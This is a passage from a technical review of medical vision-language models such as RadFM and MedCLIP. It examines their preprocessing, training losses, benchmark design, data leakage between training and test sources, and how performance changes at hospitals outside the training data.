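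The opposite problem also occurs, when the question contains the answer. One of the developers' published examples describes a 19-year-old with a mass that doctors could feel under the left side of the jaw, then asks where the lesion was on MRI. The expected answer is that same region, so a model could answer correctly without using the image.

Another part of the Radiopaedia data pairs a diagnosis with the disease's typical signs. Wu and colleagues call this task rationale diagnosis, but the signs come from Radiopaedia's general description of the disease, so they are the same for every patient with that disease. In one published example, a patient was thought to have a razor in his mouth. RadFM reproduced word for word the reference paragraph on how foreign objects look on X-rays, then identified the object as teeth. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RadFM's explanations resemble background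 knowledge more than reasoning about the case.

### From a scan to 32 tokens

RadFM processes every scan as a volume:

1. Software resizes a 2D image to 512 by 512 pixels and repeats it to make four identical slices. For a 3D scan, it resizes each slice to 256 by 256 pixels to save memory, and changes the number of slices to a multiple of four, up to 64.
2. The software cuts the volume into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and four slices. A 12-layer 3D vision transformer turns each patch into an embedding that also encodes its position, and each layer mixes information between patches.
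3. A connector called a perceiver reduces the patch embeddings to 32 image tokens. It has 32 learned vectors, called queries, and computes how much weight each query should give to each patch. GLoRIA weights image regions in a similar way, but its weights depend on the words of a report, while the perceiver starts from the same 32 queries for every scan.
4. The 32 tokens replace a placeholder in the text. A language model with 13 billion parameters, which already had training on medical text, then writes the answer.

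An X-ray is divided into 256 patches, 16 wide, 16 high and one deep. A CT scan with 300 slices is reduced to 64 slices and divided into 1,024 patches, eight wide, eight high and 16 deep. The table also includes an MRI volume with 24 slices.

| Scan | Size after resizing | Patches | Image tokens | Patches per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 512 × 512 × 4 | 256 | 32 | 8 |
| MRI, 24 slices | 256 × 256 × 24 | 384 | 32 | 12 |
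| CT, 300 slices | 256 × 256 × 64 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |

If a prompt includes four scans, the language model receives 128 image tokens. The encoder and the perceiver process each scan separately, so only the language model can compare them. It might, for example, have to relate a T1-weighted and a T2-weighted MRI sequence from 32 tokens each.

According to the notes on the project's code page, *RadFM*, each training batch contains either 2D or 3D scans, not both. In a mixed batch, the software would have to copy each X-ray until it was as deep as the CT volumes.

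### The loss and the two training stages

At each position in the training text, the loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{l} w_l\,\log p(T_l\mid V_{<l},\,T_{<l})$$

Here $T_l$ is the token at position $l$, and $V_{<l}$ and $T_{<l}$ are the images and text that come before it. The weight $w_l$ is 3 for tokens in medical terms from the Unified Medical Language System and 1 for other words. It is 0 for image placeholders and for the user's question, since the model only needs to write the answer. Text from PMC-Inline has no question, so all its words have a weight of 1 or 3.

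If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss if it is "the" and 2.08 if it is "effusion". Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59 for "the" and by 1.76 for "effusion". Training therefore favours better predictions of medical terms over ordinary words. However, the weight does not depend on context, so "effusion" counts equally in "no effusion" and "large effusion".

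The loss also depends on exact wording. If the reference report says "cardiomegaly", training lowers the probability of "enlarged heart" at that point, although the model can learn from many reports that both are common. Wu and colleagues list a similar weakness in automatic scoring among their limitations, giving the example of "MRI" and "magnetic resonance imaging", which mean the same thing but share no words.

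Wu and colleagues kept all the MIMIC-CXR reports, including their comparisons with earlier scans. In one published example, RadFM received a single X-ray and wrote that parts of the chest "appear unchanged", probably because it had learned the phrase from such reports. It also wrote that there was no pleural effusion, but the radiologist had reported a moderate to large one. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's developers removed references to change over time from the X-ray reports used to pretrain MedGemma, a family of open medical models.

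RadFM's training has two stages with the same settings but different data. Pre-training uses all of MedMD, because the developers hoped that even noisy research papers would familiarise the model with medical terms and images. Fine-tuning then uses the cleaner RadMD.

The developers say that RadFM is still far from clinically useful because it cannot reliably write long, accurate texts. Its reports sometimes omit whether a finding is on the left or the right. Radiologists rated answers from 0 to 5, where 3 meant that about half the information was correct. Neither RadFM nor any of the models compared with it averaged more than 3.

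### What resizing and rescaling may discard

Resizing removes the true scale of a scan. Suppose an adult's CT slices are 400 mm wide and a child's are 200 mm wide. After resizing, both are 256 pixels wide, so a 10 mm nodule in the adult and a 5 mm nodule in the child are both 6.4 pixels across. The model doesn't receive the scale as an input, though it might infer it from the surrounding bones.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RadFM cannot reliably generate measurements, such as a tumour width of 3 cm, because their 3D scans came from the internet without the spacing between pixels. They consider such measurements crucial in a report.

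The developers could have preserved scale if they had known the spacing. *Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model pretrained on CT scans resampled so that every point represents 1.5 mm in each direction. A 10 mm nodule is then about 6.7 points wide, whatever the size of the patient.

Resizing can also remove small findings. If 300 CT slices become 64, each new slice covers almost five old ones, so a nodule that appeared on only two slices may become faint. Resizing every 2D image to a square changes the proportions of X-rays that were not square. This distorts angles and round shapes, but it doesn't change the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's width.

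The loss of density on CT is an inference from how RadFM rescales brightness. Its software applies min-max scaling, which sets the darkest point in an image to 0 and the brightest to 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

If the minimum and maximum come from each scan separately, the same tissue can have different values in different patients. In a CT scan that runs from −1,000 to +1,000 on the Hounsfield scale, water becomes 0.5. If another patient has a metal implant that raises the maximum to +3,000, water becomes 0.25, and 0.5 now corresponds to +1,000, the density of hard bone. The model can still compare tissues within a scan, but water no longer has the same value in every scan.

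Most of the 3D scans were probably already missing their original densities. The code for preparing the Radiopaedia scans includes a step called "jpg2nii", which suggests that the developers built the volumes from JPGs. An ordinary JPG has only 256 shades of grey and does not record how they correspond to Hounsfield values. Wu and colleagues do not mention density in their list of limitations.

This loss would make some tasks impossible. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) includes prompts for the volumes of organs in cubic centimetres and their average Hounsfield values, neither of which a model could calculate from a scan prepared in RadFM's way.

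The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google's models preserve CT density by using fixed ranges. Their software stores three versions of each slice in the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. In MedGemma 1.5, red covers −1,024 to +1,024 Hounsfield units, green covers −135 to +215 for soft tissue, and blue covers 0 to 80 for the brain. A difference of 20 units takes up a quarter of the blue range, but only 1% of the range when RadFM scales a scan that runs from −1,000 to +1,000. The developers kept min-max scaling for MRI, where brightness has no absolute meaning.

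A fixed range can lose information too. The 2026 model with the 1.5 mm grid was trained on CT scans in which every value below −175 had been set to −175. This keeps detail in the abdominal organs but makes lung tissue, at −700, indistinguishable from air, at −1,000.

### What 32 tokens may leave out

Although 32 tokens is only about 3% of the original 1,024 patches, the tokens may retain a larger share of the useful information, because each token is a long list of numbers and much of a scan is empty space or predictable anatomy. The transformer can also combine information from many patches into one embedding before the perceiver reduces the number of embeddings.

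Small findings are the most likely to lose detail. In the adult CT scan above, a patch is 50 mm wide and 50 mm high. If the scan covers 300 mm from top to bottom, the patch is about 19 mm deep. A 10 mm nodule fills only about 1% of that volume, and the patch's embedding is then one of 1,024 that the model compresses into 32 tokens.

The perceiver also compresses the scan without using the question. It produces the same 32 tokens whether the user asks about a rib fracture or the liver, so the tokens must hold enough information to answer any question. If the perceiver leaves out a small fracture, the language model cannot recover it from the image.

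The developers did not measure how much RadFM loses in this way. They wrote that testing components separately was too expensive because of the size of the data and the model, which has about 14 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether RadFM would do better with more tokens, smaller patches or more 3D scans.

### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

Many newer models give the language model much more visual information than RadFM does. MedGemma 1.5 processes a CT scan as up to 85 slices with 256 tokens each, or 21,760 tokens, 680 times as many as RadFM. If the scan has more slices, the software picks 85 at equal intervals, so it can miss a finding that lies between them. *VoluCompose* (2026) combines similar content from different slices and adjusts the number of tokens to the scan, while *MedVTok* (2026) trains a single encoder for 2D and 3D images to preserve differences between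 slices. Some designs also change how the language model receives the image. *Mr3D-VL* (2026), a model for MRI, feeds it image features at different resolutions, following general-purpose models that insert such features at several layers instead of only at the start. *NV-Reason-CT* notes that many systems with a 3D encoder, including RadFM, still give the language model a one-dimensional sequence of tokens. These systems do not carry each token's 3D coordinates through the language model.

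More tokens are not always necessary. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that the right design depends on the task. A few selected slices may be enough if they show the decisive finding, but measuring the extent of a tumour requires information from the whole volume.

Training methods have also changed. MedGPT-oss's developers first trained the image encoder and connector while keeping the language model fixed, then trained all three on longer texts and finally on instructions. For MedGemma 1.5, Google's developers kept the image encoder fixed and trained the language model on images and text. They then trained it to match the probabilities produced by larger or more specialised models, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Google's developers have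 also become more selective about data. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, they used only single-panel images from PMC-OA and dropped two question-answer collections because of possible quality problems.

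## What the developers' own tests show

MedCLIP's developers tested their model only on chest X-rays, while RadFM's developers also used mammograms, spine X-rays, CT and MRI. Both teams reported that their models scored much higher than earlier ones. However, most of the test images came from collections that had also supplied training images, so the scores are better evidence of how the models perform at hospitals represented in the training data than at new ones.

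### MedCLIP on four sets of chest X-rays

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested MedCLIP on four sets of images. CheXpert-5x200 and MIMIC-5x200 both contain 200 images for each of five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Every image has only one of the five, and the model has to pick which one. The COVID set has 3,000 test images with or without COVID-19, and the RSNA set has 3,538 that show either pneumonia or normal lungs. The table gives zero-shot accuracy with single prompts, and the MedCLIP results are for its Swin Transformer version.

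| Test set | Guessing | CLIP | ConVIRT | GLoRIA | MedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert-5x200 | 20% | 20% | 42% | 43% | 59% |
| MIMIC-5x200 | 20% | 19% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| COVID | 50% | 51% | 52% | 71% | 80% |
| RSNA | 50% | 50% | 47% | 58% | 74% |

CLIP, which learned from internet images, did no better than guessing. A version of MedCLIP with the older ResNet-50 image encoder scored 55%, 50%, 85% and 74%, so the newer encoder explains little of MedCLIP's lead.

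The first two test sets come from the hospitals that supplied MedCLIP's training images. The developers kept the test images out of training, but the training data came from the same scanners and reflected the same reporting habits. GLoRIA and ConVIRT each had this advantage on only one set, because GLoRIA was trained only on X-rays from Stanford and ConVIRT only on X-rays from Boston. GLoRIA's accuracy was ten points lower in Boston than at Stanford, so the change of hospital may explain part of MedCLIP's lead over it in Boston. It cannot explain MedCLIP's ten-point lead over ConVIRT there, since ConVIRT was trained on Boston X-rays.

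The 5x200 images are also easier to classify than those seen in practice, because real patients often have several findings at once. The CheXpert-5x200 labels almost certainly come from software, since the 700 CheXpert studies that radiologists labelled are too few to supply 200 images with each finding alone. MedCLIP's score may therefore again partly reflect agreement with the labelling software.

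RSNA is better evidence of how MedCLIP performs at a new hospital, because its images come from the National Institutes of Health, which supplied none of MedCLIP's training data. It does not test a new disease, since pneumonia was among the 14 findings MedCLIP learned. The task also seems fairly easy. The developers trained a simple classifier on the output of a frozen network with random weights, and the classifier reached 64%, which suggests that crude properties of the images are enough to separate many of the cases.

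Wang and colleagues write that zero-shot MedCLIP beat the other models even when those had a classifier trained for the task. Their results support this on three of the datasets but not on RSNA, where trained classifiers reached 78% with ConVIRT's encoder and 80% with GLoRIA's. Zero-shot MedCLIP scored 74% there, or 77% when it averaged several prompts.

Later independent tests support the developers' results on images from a hospital whose data MedCLIP was trained on. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports zero-shot AUCs of 0.74 to 0.92 for MedCLIP on MIMIC-CXR's test images.

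### The claim about 20,000 images

Wang and colleagues also trained MedCLIP on smaller samples of their data. With 20,000 images, it scored 44.8% on CheXpert-5x200, slightly above GLoRIA trained on about 191,000 images and ConVIRT trained on 369,000. On a test of 1,000 images, the standard error of such a score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead over GLoRIA is too small to show which model was better. Matching GLoRIA with about a tenth of the images would still be substantially more efficient.

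MedCLIP's 14 training labels include all five findings in the test, whereas GLoRIA and ConVIRT had only the reports. The comparison is therefore good evidence that labels help a model learn the labelled findings quickly, but it does not show whether 20,000 images would be enough for findings outside those 14, or for another hospital.

### COVID-19 as a new disease

MedCLIP scored 80% on COVID-19, a disease absent from its training images, but this depended on prompts that described the disease's appearance. The result suggests that once a model has learned to recognise opacity and consolidation, it can use this to identify a new disease if someone describes the disease in those terms. The test images also had the same modality and body region as the training images, so the result supports only a limited kind of transfer.

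It is less clear whether MedCLIP used the whole description. The prompts specified where in the lungs the opacities were, but if most of the negative images showed healthy lungs, a model that responded to any opacity would also score well. Prompts that gave the wrong location would have helped test this.

Another reason for doubt is that Wang and colleagues do not name the hospitals that supplied the images, and public COVID-19 sets from that period often combined positive images from some sources with negative images from others. The two groups can then differ in contrast, patient age or scanner as well as in disease. Zero-shot MedCLIP had not trained on these images, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them, but a difference in contrast could still make it match one group more closely to "opacity".

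On the same set, a classifier trained on MedCLIP's frozen embeddings scored slightly lower, at 79%. The developers took this as a sign of MedCLIP's strength when training data are scarce. A simpler possible explanation is that the classifier learned to label too many images negative, because only 19% of its 2,162 training images were positive, compared with 49% of the test images.

A later paper, *XBench* (2025), also links performance to the wording of the prompt. Two models did better on COVID-19 than two others that had beaten them on familiar diseases, and the paper attributes this to more detailed prompts.

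### The five tasks of RadBench

RadFM's developers, Wu and colleagues, built a benchmark called RadBench and used it to compare RadFM with three open models: OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose VLM; Med-Flamingo, a version of it adapted for medicine; and MedVInT, which was trained on the PMC-VQA questions. The score for the last three tasks in the table is BLEU, roughly the percentage of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer.

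| Task | Cases | Score | RadFM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the modality | 14,419 | Accuracy | 93.0% | 84.3% |
| Say whether a disease is present | 112,256 | Accuracy | 80.6% | 50.4% |
| Answer a question about the image | 7,329 | BLEU | 30.6 | 14.1 |
| Write a report | 2,098 | BLEU | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Give a diagnosis and its typical signs | 1,000 | BLEU | 34.6 | 8.4 |

Eight people checked the cases for the last three tasks. They removed images from outside radiology, questions about size, and reports that compared the scan with earlier ones. This made the tests fairer but excluded some of what radiologists do every day. The checkers judged the answers against the text of the reports, so a mistake in a report could remain in the test.

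The other models could not process 3D volumes, so Wu and colleagues gave them only the central slice of each CT or MRI scan. That slice may not have shown a tumour near the top of the scan. Part of RadFM's lead on 3D scans may therefore come from receiving more of the scan. This is an advantage of its design, but it does not show that RadFM interprets a given image better.

The missing slices do not explain the poor diagnosis scores, because the other models also scored about 50% on ordinary X-rays. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67. MedVInT scored 49% and 0.67, and Med-Flamingo 50% and 0.66, so both probably answered "yes" to almost everything. The scoring software may have contributed, since it converted each answer to "yes" or "no", whichever was closer in spelling. RadFM's training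 had included giving short answers to such questions, so its 30-point lead reflects both better image reading and more familiarity with the format.

### An average dominated by chest X-rays

RadFM's accuracy of 80.6% on diagnosis covers five collections of very different sizes. Guessing would give about 50% on each.

| Collection | Images | Cases | RadFM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-Mix | Chest X-rays | 91,204 | 83.6% |
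| RadChest-CT | Chest CT | 7,554 | 73.0% |
| VinDr-SpineXR | Spine X-rays | 2,688 | 68.8% |
| VinDr-Mammo | Mammograms | 9,946 | 60.0% |
| VinDr-PCXR | Children's chest X-rays | 1,044 | 56.3% |

CXR-Mix supplies 81% of the cases. Weighting each accuracy by the number of cases gives about 80%, close to the published average. If every collection counts equally, the mean is

$$\frac{83.6+73.0+68.8+60.0+56.3}{5}\approx 68.3\%$$

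If RadFM had guessed on all four of the smaller collections, the weighted average would still have been about 77%, so how well the model reads mammograms or CT barely affects it. Both averages are correct, but the weighted one measures performance on a random RadBench case. For a hospital that wants help with mammograms, the 60.0% figure is the relevant one.

RadFM scored lowest on children's chest X-rays, although the best-scoring collection was also chest X-rays and RadFM had trained on about 6,500 images from the same source as the children's X-rays. Its F1 on the children's X-rays was 0.38. If the classes were exactly balanced, this and the accuracy imply that it detected only about 26% of the diseases it was asked about and raised false alarms in 14% of the negative cases. Its accuracy on mammograms was similar, but the same calculation gives a detection rate of 66%, with false alarms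 in 46% of the negative cases.

These tasks are difficult, but specialised classifiers seem to have done better than RadFM. In *K-Diag*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 separately on each VinDr collection. The resulting classifiers reached AUCs of 0.71 for children's chests, 0.83 for mammograms and 0.87 for spines. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow similar bell curves, these correspond to accuracies of roughly 65%, 75% and 79% on balanced tests. The comparison is rough because the studies grouped rare diseases differently, but it suggests that RadFM's breadth made it somewhat less accurate.

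The CXR-Mix score may be slightly too high. The *K-Diag* paper lists 11 public collections in CXR-Mix, including NIH ChestX-ray14, RSNA and SIIM-ACR. RSNA and SIIM-ACR reuse X-rays from the NIH archive with new labels. The researchers split each collection into training and test images separately, and they do not mention checking for duplicates. The same X-ray could therefore be among the training images from one collection and the test images from another.

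Summaries of the results can omit these differences. A later review, *General artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and treatment of cancer*, describes RadFM's performance as high on every task and cites its score of 92.95% on modality recognition. Wu and colleagues themselves considered naming the modality to be of little clinical interest and included the task as a minimum requirement.

### Zero-shot tests on familiar sources

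Wu and colleagues call their RadBench results zero-shot because the prompts contained no worked examples. But RadFM was trained on data from every collection in RadBench, and on the same five tasks. The results therefore mostly measure how RadFM performs on new cases from collections it was trained on.

The developers kept the training and test cases separate. If a research paper supplied a test case, they removed all of that paper's other cases from training. They trained on Radiopaedia cases published before 2023 and tested on later ones. These precautions make it harder for a model to succeed by memorising particular cases, but they do not add new scanners or writing habits to the test.

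Wu and colleagues recognised this problem in a competing model, MedVInT. They remark that it does better than RadFM on its own test set, PMC-VQA, but generalises poorly to other questions. MedVInT's BLEU score was 23.7 on PMC-VQA, 5.7 on questions from case reports and 1.6 on Radiopaedia questions about 3D scans. RadFM scored 18.0, 40.5 and 23.2, but it had been trained on data from all three sources, so its lead on the last two sets is weak evidence that it generalises better. The remark about MedVInT is also too sweeping, since MedVInT scored 24.8 and 35.1 on two other question sets, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Comparisons between sets are uncertain because BLEU scores depend on the length and style of the expected answers.

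Some newer papers define their terms more carefully. *Distribution-Based Masked Medical Vision-Language Model Using Structured Reports* (2025) uses "zero-shot" for known conditions in images from other clinical sources, and treats COVID-19 separately as a new disease. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) states that its zero-shot results cover findings "represented during pretraining". Alfattni likewise asks readers to judge a model by the specific kind of transfer it has demonstrated, and distinguishes performing several tasks on a familiar dataset from working on data from a new institution.

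### Word overlap and radiologists' ratings

RadFM's largest relative gains were in writing, where automatic scores are least reliable. Wu and colleagues also gave OpenFlamingo, a general model with no medical training, a few worked examples before asking it for chest X-ray reports. Its BLEU score on MIMIC-CXR rose from 5.1 to 23.8, above RadFM's 19.4. On disease diagnosis, it stayed at about 50% even with worked examples, so it had evidently learned the style of a report without learning to recognise disease. On a stricter measure, the share of a model's medical terms that also occur in the reference, RadFM scored 46% and OpenFlamingo 17%.

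The developers therefore also asked three radiologists, each with at least a year of clinical experience, to rate answers from 0 to 5. They rated 400 cases for each of the three writing tasks, with the models' answers shown in random order beside the reference answer. In a trial on 20 cases, all three gave the same rating in 19. The models rated included GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM of 2023. Because GPT-4V could accept only a few flat images, radiologists selected the most informative slices for it, using the reference answers as a guide.

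RadFM averaged 2.87 on visual questions, while GPT-4V averaged 2.13. This is stronger evidence than the central-slice comparisons because GPT-4V benefited from an expert's selection and the raters could accept different wording. However, all 1,200 cases came from Radiopaedia, a major source of RadFM's training data.

### Results after fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned RadFM on public datasets and compared it with the best specialised models they knew of. For grading brain tumours on MRI, RadFM reached an AUC of 0.906, against 0.881 for the specialised model. For lung nodules on CT, it reached 0.832, against 0.821. At writing reports for OpenI X-rays, it was slightly better by some measures and slightly worse by others.

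The MRI and nodule datasets are not listed among RadFM's training sources, so these results are evidence that its image encoder is a useful starting point for new data. The brain tumour comparison is uncertain, however, because the 95% confidence interval for RadFM's AUC (0.857 to 0.921) includes the specialised model's score.

### The 163 unseen PadChest findings

The most demanding of RadFM's own tests used PadChest, the Spanish collection that was not used in its training. Wu and colleagues excluded findings that were training labels or had fewer than ten cases, which left 163. For each finding, they asked the models whether it was present, using equal numbers of images with and without it. The test combined a new hospital with new findings, though still on chest X-rays. The other models scored about 50% throughout, and RadFM did better on many findings.

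The margin is hard to summarise because the preprint charts accuracies for 100 findings and gives no average over all 163. Small samples also make individual results unreliable. A model guessing on ten positive and ten negative images has about a 6% chance of reaching 70% accuracy, so a few of the 163 findings could look promising by luck.

"Unseen" here also means only that the findings were absent from the diagnosis labels. RadFM was also trained on hundreds of thousands of reports and millions of passages from research papers. Radiologists mention many findings that no label list contains, so the training data may have paired some of these terms with images that show them. The test is evidence that RadFM can identify findings outside its list of labels, which is useful in practice, but not that it can recognise findings absent from all its training data.

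*K-Diag*, the same group's earlier classifier, was trained on CXR-Mix and tested in a similar way, with the names of new findings as queries. On PadChest images labelled by radiologists, it reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 14 of 106 unseen findings and at least 0.6 for 79. For the other 27, it performed close to chance or worse. Transfer to new findings evidently varies greatly between findings, even within one modality and one hospital.

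### The case for shared benchmarks

Despite these weaknesses, fixed test sets are useful because they stop each team from choosing images and questions that suit its own model, and they let readers tell whether a later model has improved. RadBench also combined 2D and 3D scans when most medical VLMs accepted only 2D images. Its developers published separate scores for each collection, including the low ones, with confidence intervals, so readers can recalculate the averages and find weaknesses that the headline figure doesn't show.

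MedCLIP's test sets remain in use four years later. In *Clinical Trajectory Alignment for Medical Vision-Language Pre-training*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared MedCLIP with seven other earlier models and their own, MedCTA. On MIMIC-5x200, they measured how often the image a model ranked as the best match for a text showed the right finding. MedCLIP scored 46% and MedCTA 80%. Yan and colleagues describe their test data as separate from their training data. The individual images are separate, but MedCTA was trained on data from the same Boston hospital.

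Papers that use the same dataset may still test models differently, however. MedCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on RSNA was 74% in its developers' balanced sample and 84% in the newer comparison. The gap is far larger on COVIDx, another COVID-19 collection, where a model called MGCA scored 92% in Yan and colleagues' test but 37% in *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025). The two tests probably differed in their classes, prompts or selection of images, so scores are comparable only within each paper.

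## Tests at hospitals outside the training data

A good score on new patients from a hospital in the training data can hide how much a model relies on that hospital's equipment and practices. Researchers first measured this reliance in ordinary image classifiers, before medical VLMs were common. The evidence on VLMs is less complete. Some scores fall at a new hospital, one rises for reasons largely unrelated to the model, and several developers publish only one of the two scores needed to calculate the difference.

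### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three US hospital systems. They had 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana, the source of OpenI. Their best result came from a network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images, which had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

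The likely cause was a difference in how common pneumonia was. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed it, but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images and only 20% of the others. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. If ties count as half, its AUC is

$$\frac{1+0.92-0.20}{2}=0.86$$

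Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. Their networks could easily have learned it, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from each one.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The resulting network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

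Testing at a different hospital did not always lower the score. Networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at the NIH did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, although each did worse at the other's. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 1% of the images there, about 38 cases, showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

COVID-19 made the problem worse because positive and negative images often came from different sources, so the source almost revealed the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*,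 the shortcuts included left and right markers, written annotations and image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good external score does not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. For example, many hospitals use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. A network that has learned to associate the look of a portable X-ray with severe disease could score well at many hospitals without recognising the disease itself. A low external score is still good evidence of a problem.

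### Transfer and traces of the source

These classifiers learned from labels alone. In August 2026, Bouaziz and colleagues ran related tests on image encoders and on contrastive models that match X-rays with text.

Classifiers trained on NIH labels reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88 at Stanford, which looks reassuring. The result covers the seven findings that both collections label, including pneumonia, edema and pneumothorax. Stanford's labels were not used for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop. The better of the two encoders had learned from unlabelled chest X-rays through BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image.

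But the paper reports no score for held-out NIH images, so the AUC of 0.87 at Stanford could be a large drop or no drop at all. Bouaziz and colleagues also describe the better encoder's training images only as chest X-rays. If some came from Stanford, the hospital was not entirely new to that encoder.

The researchers then tried to adapt the classifier to Stanford using the hospital's images without their labels. One method, DANN, trains the encoder to produce features that prevent a second network from telling which hospital an image came from. The AUC rose at first, then fell as they gave this objective more weight. A hospital without labelled images would struggle to use the early gain because it could not measure when the AUC began to fall. CORAL, which matches the statistical spread of the features from the two hospitals, gave less erratic results.

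The contrastive models did much worse at finding the exact text paired with each OpenI image. They ranked it in the top ten for 0.22% of images, or about 15 of 6,800. Guessing would find ten, and a difference of five could easily be luck. The paper defines a fairer score that would accept any equivalent text, but Bouaziz and colleagues could not calculate it because they had no verified list of equivalent texts.

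For the same number of entries, however, a table in the supplement gives a top-ten rate of 1.3%, about nine times chance, without naming the model. One of the encoders had been pretrained on OpenI and was excluded from the main comparison for that reason. If the table describes that encoder, the two results are compatible. Otherwise, retrieval at the new hospital was poor but clearly better than guessing.

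The supplement also reports zero-shot results for two published VLMs on Stanford's images. CheXzero had an average AUC of 0.56 on five findings and CXR-CLIP had 0.58, both only slightly better than guessing. But a standard CLIP model that Gao and colleagues trained on a sample of Boston X-rays had an AUC of 0.82 at Stanford. In another supplementary table, 13 image networks all average between 0.48 and 0.51 on Stanford's labels, although some of the same architectures did far better in the paper's other tests. This suggests a fault in the supplementary tests, such as mismatched labels, more than a general failure to transfer, so the two VLMs' scores deserve little weight.

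Bouaziz and colleagues next tested whether the embeddings contained information about where an image came from. OpenI does not record the hospital, so they used two substitutes derived from the folders in which the processed images were stored. Linear probes could predict both from the frozen embeddings, even for patients not used to train the probes. The folders may correspond to hospitals, scanners or merely batches of files, so this is weaker evidence than that of Zech and colleagues, whose network identified the hospital itself. It also does not show that a model uses the information for diagnosis.

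Removing the information made the models less useful. Bouaziz and colleagues chart three methods:

- Instance normalisation, which standardises the features of each image separately, removed the most source information and cost the most accuracy.
- Adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when a second network can identify the source, came in between on both counts.
- CORAL changed both the least.

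One plausible reason for the trade-off is that some features that reveal an image's source also carry medical evidence. Contrast, for example, varies between scanners, but it also helps to distinguish fluid from air. A method that suppresses all differences in contrast would therefore remove some medical evidence along with the traces of the scanner.

### Written reports and answers

For generative models, a common external test is to train on MIMIC-CXR and write reports for OpenI. Zhang, Song and colleagues ran this test in *AR-RRG* (November 2026), without fine-tuning their system on OpenI. The system detects abnormal areas, retrieves a similar MIMIC-CXR report and matching phrases, and passes them to a language model together with 16 image tokens.

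The table gives BLEU-4 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how many sequences of up to four words a generated report shares with the radiologist's.

| System | Fine-tuned on OpenI | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | Yes | 0.103 | 0.165 | +0.062 |
| KARGEN | Yes | 0.140 | 0.180 | +0.040 |
| JPGR | Yes | 0.111 | 0.193 | +0.082 |
| PromptMRG | No | 0.112 | 0.098 | −0.014 |
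| AR-RRG | No | 0.152 | 0.201 | +0.049 |

AR-RRG scored higher in Indiana than in Boston, but so did all 15 systems that Zhang and colleagues list as fine-tuned on OpenI, with an average gain of 0.057. OpenI's reports are evidently easier to match, perhaps because they are shorter or more uniform. PromptMRG's change in score was about 0.07 below that average, and AR-RRG's was less than 0.01 below it. This comparison gives only a rough estimate of the effect of changing hospitals, since fine-tuning also contributes to the average gain, but it is fairer than the raw difference.

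It is unclear whether AR-RRG's Indiana reports were medically correct. For Boston, Zhang and colleagues also compared the findings in the generated and original reports, and the F1 score over 14 labels was 0.63. They give no such score for Indiana, and word overlap is only a loose guide to whether the findings match. In their Boston tests, adding the image tokens and fine-tuning the language model doubled BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap, from 0.074 to 0.152, but raised the F1 score only from 0.58 to 0.63.

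Performance on question answering drops clearly, which is a more familiar pattern. In *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026) tried to use pretraining to make a model less sensitive to the source of its data. Their model, Robust-MMR, learns by filling in hidden parts of images and captions. An extra term in the loss pulls together the embeddings of clinically similar cases from different sources.

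On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, Robust-MMR's accuracy was 83.3% in-domain and 78.9% cross-domain, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. The accuracy of the strongest competitor, CPRD, fell by 8.1 points, from 83.2% to 75.1%. Robust-MMR also had the highest cross-domain scores on two other question sets, with 74.6% on SLAKE and 77.0% on VQA-2019, but the paper has no in-domain scores for these.

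It is hard to tell how much of these drops comes from a change of hospital. The pretraining images came from medical publications, so they already represented many hospitals, and the evaluation protocol does not specify how the in-domain and cross-domain questions differ by hospital. The question sets also differ in scan type and phrasing, which may account for part of the drops.

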